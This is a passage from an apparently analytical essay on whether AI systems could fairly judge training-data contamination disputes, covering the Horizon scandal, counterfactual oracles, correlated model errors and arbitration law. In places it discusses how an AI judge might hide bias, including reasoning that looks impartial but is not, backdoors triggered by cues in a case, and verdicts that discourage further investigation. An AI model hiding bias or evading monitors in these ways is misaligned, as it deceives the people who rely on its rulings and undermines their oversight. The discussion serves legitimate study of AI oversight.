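Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence, and its value depends on how often a biased judge would give itself away. A clean transcript lowers the same 5% suspicion to about 0.5% if a biased judge would reveal its bias in writing 90% of the time, but only to about 3.6% if it would do so 30% of the time. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. If this trend continues in more capable models, people will learn least from the reasoning of the judges they are least able to check in other ways. Developers would make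 this worse if they rewarded a judge for reasoning that looked impartial, because the judge could learn to look impartial without being impartial.

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity rather than from what it writes. Investigators could use it to check whether a contamination judge internally represents which company made it, and whether that affects the verdict. They might find the pattern of activity that corresponds to "the accused is my maker", suppress it, and see whether the verdict changed. A cruder test, which needs no access to the model's internals, is to replace OpenAI's name with Anthropic's throughout the file and run the case again. A changed verdict would be hard to explain without bias, but an unchanged one would prove little, because a capable judge could probably recognise its maker's records without the name.

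In the more sophisticated version, investigators would have difficulty knowing that they had found the right pattern. A superintelligence might represent its maker in several ways, or use concepts that people don't have. Researchers could train small judges with a deliberate bias and see whether their tools detect it, just as examiners plant drafts. But detecting a planted bias in a small model would be limited evidence that the tools could find an unintended bias that a superintelligence had picked up in training.

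## What could go wrong if everyone relied on one system?

Mistakes that the examiners miss matter more when more people rely on the same judge. If every company, journal and university sends its contamination disputes to one system, a single fault can affect all of them, and there may be no other judge whose different answer would reveal it.

### One mistake in every case

Suppose 40 disputes in a year depend on how often large groups of agents find an unusual approach on their own. If a different human panel decides each one, and each panel has a 30% chance of underestimating that rate, about 12 will do so. The companies that lose those cases can point to the roughly 28 rulings that went the other way, and somebody will ask why similar cases ended differently.

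Now suppose that one AI decides all 40 and has a 30% chance of underestimating it. The average number of mistakes is still 12, but there is now a 70% chance of no mistakes and a 30% chance of 40. If the AI does underestimate it, all 40 rulings will be consistent, and people may take this as a sign that they are right.

### The Horizon scandal

Something like this happened in Britain with Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. From 1999 it recorded the sales and cash of about 11,000 local branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran the branches, and their contracts made them pay for any shortfall. If Horizon recorded more cash than was in the till, they owed the difference.

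Some of these shortfalls were not real. At the branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, for example, the screen froze while the subpostmaster was recording a cash delivery. Each further press of Enter recorded the delivery again, so Horizon's records included £24,000 that the branch had never received. Between 1999 and 2015, courts wrongly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting based on faulty Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. In all, 236 people went to prison, including Seema Misra, who was eight weeks pregnant.

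The law of evidence made it easier to convict them. Before 2000, anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly, according to Harris (2025), writing for a law firm. A 1999 act established the present rule that courts presume a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025).

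Defendants could challenge the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence they needed. This was also true in civil cases. When the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, for £25,859, he represented himself and asked for records of other branches' complaints. Subpostmasters were making 12,000 to 15,000 calls a month about technical problems, but the Post Office did not disclose the details. In defence of this, its solicitor later said the request was onerous. Castleton lost in 2007, and legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

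People had noticed the faults long before then. Fujitsu knew of bugs in 1999, and in 2003 an expert appointed by both sides in another case reported that Horizon could have caused the discrepancies. The Post Office settled that case and kept prosecuting. In 2009 Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters, according to its article *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The Post Office brought in forensic accountants in 2012, dismissed them in 2015, and spent more than £100 million fighting a lawsuit that 555 subpostmasters eventually joined. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained "bugs, errors and defects" that could cause shortfalls. Courts began quashing convictions the next year, and in 2024 Parliament overturned about 900 of them by law, as Flinders reports in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response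 to Capture appeals*.

Each subpostmaster could see the problem at only one branch, and the only organisations that could see the whole pattern, the Post Office and Fujitsu, had reasons to deny it. Horizon may also have been right nearly all the time, which would have made each complaint less believable. Over 16 years, 11,000 branches would produce about 2.1 million monthly accounts. If, for illustration, 99.95% of these had been free of false shortfalls, more than a thousand would still have contained one.

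The presumption still appears to be in force. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked lawyers and technical experts whether to change it. One option was to make prosecutors prove that software works before a court accepts its output, according to Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025). The ministry warned that new rules of evidence would not deal with deliberate failures to disclose. On September 9, 2026, its web page still listed the exercise only as a closed call for evidence, and the government that launched it had left office. The police are preparing to use AI to sort and summarise evidence across the country by 2027. Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process* quotes a criminal lawyer who fears "a 'computer says no' culture"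 in which people treat flawed results as neutral and unchallengeable.

Horizon is an imperfect comparison for a superintelligence. It was a bookkeeping program with ordinary bugs that an expert with the right logs could find. A superintelligence would be unlikely to record a delivery of cash four times, and given the records of all those calls, it might have exposed the Horizon scandal within days. But its own mistakes might be too subtle for any expert to find, even with full access.

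The subpostmasters also knew whether they had taken the money, and some fought for twenty years because they were certain they had not. Buckmaster doesn't know whether his drafts contributed to OpenAI's proof. If a judge wrongly told him that his drafts hadn't contributed, he might believe it, so wrong verdicts about contamination could stay hidden longer than false shortfalls did.

### Power over every dispute

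The Post Office investigated and prosecuted crimes of which it was the supposed victim, and it was also responsible for the system that produced the evidence. The owner of a universal contamination judge could have a similar mix of roles. Even when the owner was not a party to a dispute, it might gain from the result, because a ruling against one AI company helps that company's competitors.

The organisation that trains the judge decides what it learns and when a new version replaces it. The organisation that runs the judge on its computers controls the instructions it receives and the logs of what it did. Either could change verdicts without the other's help, and wouldn't need to do so often. If the judge settled 1,000 disputes a year and one of them altered only the ten verdicts that mattered most to it, the judge's accuracy would fall by one percentage point. Outsiders would probably mistake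 that for ordinary error.

The host could also learn many secrets, because the judge would have to read unpublished proofs, training data and agents' messages from the parties to every dispute. If the host kept copies, it would have the drafts of every researcher who had complained and the methods of every company they had complained about. The system could then become a major source of contamination itself. Deleting the judge's memory after each case would help, but the parties would need a way to confirm the deletion.

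The judge's owner could gain influence without changing any verdicts. A small company that expected to appear before OpenAI's judge next year would have a reason not to criticise OpenAI this year. Once the alternatives had closed for lack of business, the owner could also raise its prices or refuse to hear certain cases. Putting a government in charge of the judge would remove the commercial motive, but governments also care which country's companies get credit for a discovery.

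Courts also have great power over disputes, but many people share it. Legislators write the laws, different judges hear different cases, and higher courts can overrule lower ones. With a single AI judge, anyone who secretly changed the model's parameters could change how it decided every later case.

### Answers that change what they describe

An oracle's predictions can also affect whether they come true. If a trusted oracle predicts that a company will fail, customers may leave and cause the failure. Rewarding an oracle for accuracy therefore encourages predictions that come true because people act on them.

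Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, another version of their paper on oracles, propose a way to remove this motive. They call their design a counterfactual oracle. After the oracle writes its answer, there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world, compares it with the answer, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with no reward, and people read the answer afterwards. The reward is

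R = I × S(F, o).

I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when the oracle gives its honest expectation of F. One such score is −(F − o)², which penalises large errors heavily. The oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so its best policy is to give the answer that would be right if nobody read it, and it gains nothing by influencing readers.

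Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 imaginary companies. If nobody read the oracle's prediction, each company made a fixed profit. If people read it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of whatever the oracle had predicted. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, publishing a prediction of 6 produced a profit of 7.8. As training went on, the oracle's error fell to zero when nobody read its predictions but not when people did, because it was predicting what would happen if they went unread. An oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would instead have predicted 10.5 for this company, which would have been correct only because publishing it raised the profit to 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

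Contamination disputes are mostly about the past, which no answer can change. For example, an oracle's verdict can't affect whether Buckmaster's drafts were in OpenAI's training data on September 1, so it can't be self-fulfilling in the strict sense. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend such questions for oracles whose answers people always read.

A verdict can still affect what people find out about the past. If the judge cleared OpenAI, the company might delete its records and Buckmaster might stop looking, so nobody would find evidence that the verdict was wrong. If the judge's makers rewarded it for verdicts that nobody later overturned, it could learn to give verdicts that discourage further investigation.

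A counterfactual oracle would have no such motive, but the design works only if someone can establish the right answer in the cases where the verdict goes unread. This is easy for planted cases, because the examiners recorded the coin toss. For real disputes, people could choose one case in fifty by lot and seal the judge's verdict. They would then investigate that case fully, including by retraining the model without the disputed drafts, and reward the judge for how well it had predicted the result.

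This would be expensive, and it would depart from the original design, in which the check is automatic. The investigators might also make mistakes or find that the company had lost the files. The judge would then learn to predict what investigators conclude, which is not always what happened. So counterfactual oracles could help with past events only when somebody can eventually discover the truth.

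Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers, such as "yes", "no" and "can't tell". This leaves little room for manipulation, but it also rules out the file names and page numbers that would let people check a verdict. They also warn that individually safe answers can be dangerous in combination if the oracle optimizes for more than its next reward. That warning matters for a system that judges every dispute, because it would give a great many answers.

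Published verdicts would also change later disputes. If companies learned from them that the judge gave unusual exponents a lot of weight, a dishonest company could have its agents choose different exponents before releasing a proof. The judge's record on old cases would then overstate its accuracy on new ones.

### Losing the skill to check

People who stop judging cases may lose the ability to notice when the judge is wrong. The best-known measurement of this is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It looked only at examinations that experienced doctors did without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system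 arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

A fall of six percentage points within months is a reason to worry that the doctors lost skill, but it does not prove that they did, because the study was not a randomised trial. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors may have been busier in the second.

AI can also stop people from ever learning a skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers completed a task with a programming library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and they were not significantly faster. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code. The experiment covered a single short task,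 so it is weak evidence about what people learn over a career. Shen and Tamkin did the research at Anthropic, which sells such assistants and had no obvious reason to want this result.

Both kinds of loss would affect contamination disputes. A mathematician learns to recognise an out-of-place exponent by working on proofs for years, and an investigator learns which records to ask for by asking for the wrong ones and being refused. If an AI decided every case for ten years, some of today's experts would retire and few people would have had a reason to replace them. Debates between AIs would also be less useful, because they need a human judge who can follow the final step.

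This loss would be hard to detect. The Polish researchers could measure a change only because the hospitals were still doing some examinations without AI. If people investigated a random sample of disputes before seeing the AI's verdict, some of them would stay in practice, and the results would show whether they were getting worse.

Losing some skills does little harm. Few people can extract a square root by hand, but calculators rarely fail, and anyone who doubts one can check it against another. The equivalent for contamination disputes would be to consult several AI judges.

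### Would a panel of AIs help?

If nine judges made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be much more reliable than any one of them. But AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

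This agreement may arise partly because some mistakes are easier to make than others, for people as well as machines. But a panel is still dangerous if its members tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job rather than misjudged. Still, an applicant whom the models misjudged in the same way would have gained little from applying to more firms.

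*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. The study compared 130 models and counted only the similarity beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, so AI graders' preference for their own work extends to the work of similar models. The models tested are old now, but if the trend continued, a panel of superintelligences would be less diverse than a panel of today's models.

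A formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose n judges are equally reliable, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the judges always err together. If each judge's error has variance v, the variance of their average error is

(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average error of m independent judges would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges who would carry the same information:

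m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If nine judges' errors have a correlation of r = 0.6, the effective number of independent judges is m = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.6) = 9 / 5.8, or about 1.6. Adding more judges hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which here is about 1.7.

| Number of judges | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
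| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The 60% that Kim and colleagues report is how often two models that are both wrong pick the same wrong answer, whereas the r in this formula measures whether they tend to be wrong on the same questions. In a dispute with only two possible verdicts, judges who are wrong about the same case always agree, so r is the relevant measure.

Two more recent studies measured r directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been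 wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of the questions were ambiguous, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three recent models from competing companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, pick the better of two answers. The correlation between their errors was 0.56 on one set of questions and 0.60 on another, which made the three models worth about 1.4 independent judges. On the first set, the models were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93% of the time. On the second, the average was 71% and the majority vote was right 68% of the time.

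These correlations may be somewhat too high, because when an official answer is wrong, good judges will all disagree with it and the study will count this as a shared error. When judges are right 92% of the time, a few wrong official answers could account for a large part of their apparent mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the official answers hardly changed the result for a group of weaker models, but the problem could still affect the best ones. They also warn that the formula does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

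Suppose three judges are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is wrong about 0.14% of the time. But if a shared blind spot makes all three wrong together in 5% of cases, and their other errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is wrong about 5.8% of the time, roughly forty times as often. Adding more judges with the same blind spot can't bring the majority's error rate below 5%.

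Using judges of different kinds might help, but the evidence is mixed. Hossain and colleagues found that strong and weak models shared few errors. Adding five weaker models to six strong ones raised the panel's value from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges, but the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper type of AI judge, and found that the two types made many of the same errors. However, it tested only two decision models, too few to represent the type.

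People can still use disagreement within a panel to decide which cases to concentrate on. In Kohli's study, the majority was right 91% of the time when the judges were unanimous but only 63% of the time when any of them disagreed.

A panel would also protect better against biased owners than against honest mistakes. In a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic, each company's judge might favour its owner, so the biases would oppose each other. But the judges could share a bias when a researcher complained about an AI company, because every company that trains on its customers' conversations would have an interest in a ruling that such training does little harm.

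### The case for one system

Relying on one judge has advantages. In Kohli's tests, the best single model did about as well as the panel on one set of questions and clearly better on the other sets, by up to 6.5 percentage points. People would have to know in advance which model was best. But if one judge were far better than the rest, letting the others outvote it would make the verdicts worse.

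A single judge would also treat people more equally. A doctoral student and a Fields medallist who brought the same evidence would get the same ruling, provided the judge ignored their names. With many judges, a large company could learn which ones tended to favour it and name them in its customers' contracts. Consistent rulings would help people settle disputes early because they could predict the result.

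Examiners would also have only one judge to audit. If certifying one judge takes 3,000 planted cases, certifying nine separately to the same standard would take 27,000. If examiners found a fault, the judge's maker could correct it everywhere at once, and the examiners could rerun every old case on the corrected version to see which verdicts changed.

This would be a great improvement on what happened after Horizon. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported that reviews of about 100 prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) were still delayed in July 2026. According to Flinders, by early 2026 no court had overturned a conviction linked to Capture, the software some branches used before Horizon. One member of the House of Lords pointed out that the people convicted could hardly have kept their documents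 for more than 25 years.

However, old cases can be rerun only if somebody has kept the records, and confidentiality is a reason to delete them. The parties would have to agree on an outside body to store sealed copies. A single system is also easy to audit only if its owner lets auditors in. The Post Office relied on a single system, Horizon, and dismissed the accountants it had hired to examine it.

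It would therefore make sense to keep the best judge and check it with something that makes different mistakes. Two equally accurate checks whose errors correlate at 0.1 give about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, slightly more than nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.6. An engineer who opens the training files, or an investigator who interviews the staff, is less likely to share an AI's blind spots than another AI trained on much the same text. Neither could check everything a superintelligence did, but they could review a sample of its verdicts and any case where new evidence turned up.

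## What would make the verdict binding on the side that loses?

An AI judge could pass every such check and still have no right to decide anything. If a doctoral student read all the agents' messages and correctly worked out that a draft had shaped OpenAI's proof, OpenAI should believe her, but she couldn't order it to publish a correction. The losers have to comply with a binding verdict even if they think it is wrong. Courts can issue such verdicts because the state gives them the power. An AI judge would need some other source of authority. The most likely sources are the parties' consent, its independence from them, reasons that the loser can follow, and a route of appeal.

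### Agreeing on a judge in advance

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes a small dispute in which both sides agreed beforehand on how to settle it. In June 2022 the blog's author, Scott Alexander, bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI image models would be able to follow detailed instructions within three years. They wrote five prompts, one of which asked for a stained-glass library scene in which a raven holding a key sat on a woman's shoulder. A model would draw each prompt ten times, and Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail. If he and Vitor disagreed about the result, a writer known as Gwern would decide.

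Alexander declared victory after three months. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran a data-labelling company, had his staff assess the pictures. They passed only one of the five prompts, partly because a basketball that should have been red looked orange, and Alexander withdrew his claim. In January 2024 Chen's team assessed newer pictures to settle a question in a forecasting contest, and passed two. Traders on prediction markets had put the chance of a win at 62%, and some were furious with Chen. In June 2025 a new model got all five prompts right, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

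Alexander and Vitor had chosen the test, the pass mark and the judge before either knew how the models would turn out, so the loser couldn't complain that somebody had picked the judge to beat him. But people can still resent a judge they agreed to. The traders apparently knew that their market depended on Chen's opinion, and they were angry with him anyway. A verdict over $100 is also easier to accept than one over a Millennium problem.

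Nobody had agreed on a judge before the disputes of September 2026, and now each side can guess which judges would suit it. AI companies could name a judge in the terms that future customers accept, but customers would give little real consent by clicking past a clause the company wrote. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, suggests a better approach, in which a consumer group and a business group agree on test cases for an AI arbitrator and on the correct results, or ranges of results. If the arbitrator's answers were acceptable to both groups, both would endorse it. A mathematicians' organisation could do the same with the AI companies. If they couldn't agree on the answers to the test cases, they would find that out before anyone had a proof at stake.

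Consent also binds only the people who give it. Buckmaster and OpenAI could agree to accept a ruling, but the Clay Institute would still decide who deserves the prize, and journal editors and other mathematicians would decide whom to credit. *AI-on-AI Incidents*, an article from JAMS, a company that provides mediators and arbitrators, concedes that mediation can't replace the rights of people who took no part in it, and that some facts need a public ruling from a court, a regulator or an independent investigation.

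### Judging one's own cause

An old legal rule bars people from being judges in their own cause. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a ruling that Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, had made in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares. The Lords did not believe that the shares had influenced him, and they agreed with his result, upholding an earlier judgment for the same company. They set his ruling aside because owning the shares disqualified him from deciding the case.

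The rule would bar the most capable candidates, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, from arbitrating either of the main disputes, however accurate they were. OpenAI is the accused in the Navier–Stokes dispute. Anthropic is its closest competitor and employs one of the two mathematicians whose work is at issue. In the enzyme dispute the companies' positions are reversed.

Courts let a judge with an interest in a case hear it only when nobody else could, as when every other judge has the same interest. In 1980, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled on the pay of federal judges, including its own members. If only AI companies could build a judge able to read 130 billion tokens, they might appeal to this exception, known as necessity, to argue that one of them must supply it. But a human panel with a weaker AI could hear Buckmaster's case, though more slowly and less thoroughly.

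Suppose instead that Anthropic gave a sealed copy of Claude to a university, which ran it on its own computers. Anthropic could no longer change the judge's instructions or keep copies of what it read, but any bias from the model's training would remain. Volokh warns that a company's designers might leave a back door on their employer's orders, and imagines AI judges that rule normally until certain cues appear in a case. Experts from both sides could inspect the model together, agree on its instructions and test it for such cues. They would probably catch crude tampering but might miss a subtle bias.

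A judge's independence is more convincing if its training was independent too. A neutral body could train the judge, or adapt a model whose parameters are public, so that each side could run its own copy and look for faults. Such a judge might be less capable than the companies' best models, but it would have a better claim to bind both sides than a judge that belonged to one of them. The companies' models could still provide evidence as advisers, and a finding by one of them against its own maker would deserve particular weight.

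An independent judge would also need records that both sides trust. JAMS points out that organisations tend to describe their own conduct favourably even when acting in good faith. It proposes that the parties hold joint technical sessions with neutral experts to agree on what happened, without making confidential details public. JAMS would profit from more such sessions, but the proposal is sensible. If OpenAI and Buckmaster agreed beforehand on which files the judge should read, the loser would find it harder to blame the selection.

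### Reasons the loser can follow

Losing parties usually want to know why they lost. Volokh, a law professor, would decide whether an AI should be a judge mainly by the quality of its written opinions. He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. An AI and perhaps ten average human judges would decide the same cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, would then assess their opinions without knowing who wrote them. The AI would pass if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average human's did.

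He chooses persuasion because lawyers disagree about what makes a decision correct, fair or wise. Evaluators who are persuaded by an opinion believe that its result is correct, whatever they mean by "correct". The AI could use the same standard to choose its verdict. Let M(r) be the most persuasive opinion it can write for a possible result r, and let P be a measure of how persuasive the panel would find an opinion. The AI would pick the result for which

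P(M(r))

is highest. If human judges almost never needed to revise its drafts, Volokh argues, they should promote it from assistant to judge, as a law firm promotes an associate to partner.

The better the AI was at persuading the panel, the weaker the evidence its success would provide that the result was right. Suppose a competent human writer persuades the panel 80% of the time when the result is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. Persuasion is then decent evidence, because it is about 2.7 times as likely with a right result as with a wrong one. A superintelligence might persuade the panel 99% of the time when the result was right and 97% of the time when it was wrong. Persuasion would then be only 1.02 times as likely with a right result, so the panel would learn almost nothing from being persuaded. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled persuaders,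 but all of those persuaders were human.

His argument is also narrower than its title suggests, because he would test an AI's ability to find facts by its accuracy rather than its persuasiveness. He would give it cases in which the examiners already know the truth and compare its accuracy with that of human judges. Access and influence are questions of fact, so the persuasion test would apply at most to what should follow from them.

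Volokh doesn't require the AI to report how it actually reached its result, because he thinks human judges often can't do this either. He asks only for a good argument for the result. That might satisfy readers who want to know whether a ruling is defensible, but a losing party also reads an opinion to find the mistake in it. An AI that writes to persuade would have reason to hide its weakest step. Buckmaster would get more use from a plainer ruling in which the judge listed each file it had relied on and said which finding it was least sure of.

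In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) raise a different worry, that AI judges would change what people want from a judge. They distinguish the ideal of "equitable justice" from that of "codified justice". According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, equitable justice means judges using their discretion to fit the law to an individual case, while codified justice means applying standard procedures to a set of facts. Because AI is efficient and at least appears impartial, Re and Solow-Niederman expect it both to encourage a turn towards codified justice and to benefit from that turn.

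Volokh's panel may not be a fixed standard. After ten years of reading AI opinions, its members might prefer them because those opinions had taught them what a good one looks like. Mathematicians' standards for credit could shift in the same way. If an AI judge could calculate how much a draft raised the chance of success, mathematicians might be tempted to adopt a rule that an increase of 20 percentage points earns co-authorship. They might then stop thanking a colleague whose encouragement led them to try the problem, because the calculation would not include her.

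Codified rules also have advantages. If a clear rule had been in force in August 2026, Buckmaster would have known what he risked by typing drafts into Codex. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, argues for a similar reason that textualists, who think judges should apply the words of the law as written, ought to welcome AI judges. He imagines a country in 2030 where people write the laws and an AI applies them and can give opinions in advance. But his argument assumes written law, and mathematicians have mostly had customs.

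### Do people find AI judges fair?

Some of this disagreement is about how the public would react, which researchers can test. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man who sought bail, a lighter sentence, or a refund for a camera, and always lost. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man got a hearing, and whether anyone could trace the reasoning. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and on average rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing raised the ratings by 0.30 points and traceable reasoning by 0.31.

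In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points. A hearing added 0.29 points and traceable reasoning added 0.30, and neither effect clearly depended on who the judge was. Together they would almost exactly cancel the gap, so people might consider an algorithm that offers both about as fair as a human who offers neither. A human who also offered both would be ahead again.

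These results are only a rough guide to contamination disputes. The participants were judging somebody else's loss, and they took part in 2020 and 2021, before most people had talked to a chatbot. The reasoning that Chen and colleagues described as easy to understand followed a flowchart, so anyone could see how different facts would have changed the result. A superintelligence that weighed thousands of messages probably could not show people this.

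More recent experiments have added a human to the process. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 7,651 participants. The gap disappeared when a human judge reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, even when the review was minimal, though among Black liberal participants it only narrowed. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people rated decisions by a human and an AI together much like decisions by a human alone, but with only 264 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

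The larger study warns of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a bad algorithmic process look legitimate. An AI company could do this by having a respected mathematician sign its AI judge's verdicts after a quick read. The signature might well make the losing side feel better about a verdict, but it wouldn't correct any errors in it.

### What the law allows

The most direct way to make a private verdict binding is arbitration. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, courts will enforce an arbitrator's decision, called an award, unless the losing party establishes one of four grounds for setting it aside:

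- somebody obtained the award by corruption, fraud or undue means
- the arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt
- the arbitrator refused to hear material evidence, or misbehaved in some other way that harmed a party's rights
- the arbitrator exceeded the powers that the parties had granted, or used them so badly that there was no final and definite award.

An ordinary mistake about the facts is not on the list. If an AI arbitrator wrongly concluded that Buckmaster's drafts had no influence, the ruling would still bind him. He would have a better case if OpenAI had fraudulently hidden the drafts from the arbitrator, or if the arbitrator had refused to read them. He could also object that OpenAI had built the arbitrator, unless he had knowingly agreed to this. If the parties had asked only about influence, OpenAI could challenge a ruling that also awarded him co-authorship.

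The first US challenge to an arbitrator's alleged use of AI left the main question open. In April 2025, after losing an arbitration against Valve, a video game company, John LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside (*Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*). SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports his allegation that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. The arbitrator issued the award 15 days after the final written arguments, over the Christmas holidays. LaPaglia alleged that the arbitrator had spoken of using ChatGPT for writing and of wanting to finish before a trip.

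His other evidence was weaker. The award contained claims that nobody had made in the case, including one about horror elements in the children's game Roblox. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether AI had written that paragraph, and it answered that this was likely. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), Valve replied that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's own lawyer for citing AI-invented cases. In December 2025 the court dismissed the petition without deciding who had used AI or whether it mattered. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* explains that the case raised no question of federal law and involved less than the $75,000 needed to bring it in federal court on other grounds.

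LaPaglia argued that he had agreed to "a neutral arbitrator" and had expected a person. Somebody who had agreed to an AI arbitrator couldn't make that argument. The Act doesn't define an arbitrator, so it's unclear whether the Act allows a contract to name an AI.

A Canadian court did reach the main question, in the case mentioned earlier. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that an arbitrator in Quebec had dismissed a medical clinic's claim for 1.225 million Canadian dollars as too late. Every legal authority in his award was fictitious. The arbitrator said he had written the award himself and then asked an AI tool for more authorities, which he didn't check. In April 2026 the court found that he had improperly delegated his decision and annulled the award. It allowed arbitrators to use AI for assistance, as they might use a law clerk,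 but not to let it drive the decision.

French law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, as Mayer Brown notes, so the parties probably could not appoint an AI there even if both agreed. In England, a party who complains of a serious irregularity must show that it caused substantial injustice, so a fictitious citation might not matter if the arbitrator would have reached the same result without it. A party can also lose the right to complain by failing to object to something it could have discovered with reasonable diligence. Buckmaster could hardly be expected to discover what is in OpenAI's private records, but he would need to object promptly to anything he did know about.

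The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, or if they are intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration. The Act's introductory text limits the dispute-resolution category to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, and states that final decisions must remain with humans. Developers of high-risk systems will have to keep technical records, meet standards of accuracy and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027.

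The Act could matter because Mestre works in Copenhagen and Thom in Dresden. If either of them agreed to binding arbitration with an AI company, the system that heard the case might well count as high-risk. An AI that gave only an opinion on who deserved credit, with no legal effect, probably wouldn't count.

### A route of appeal

Law reviews have discussed systems in which an AI decides minor cases first and the loser can appeal to a human. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* describes this arrangement and a variant in which the human has an AI assistant. Such an appeal makes sense if the human judges better than the AI, but appealing a superintelligence's verdicts to a human could make them worse.

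Suppose an AI judge gets 990 of 1,000 cases right and every loser appeals to a human panel. The panel overturns 6 of the 10 wrong verdicts (60%) and 99 of the 990 right ones (10%). The appeals would raise the number of wrong verdicts from 10 to 103. The panel is fairly good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, and it makes the results worse only because so few of the verdicts it reviews are wrong.

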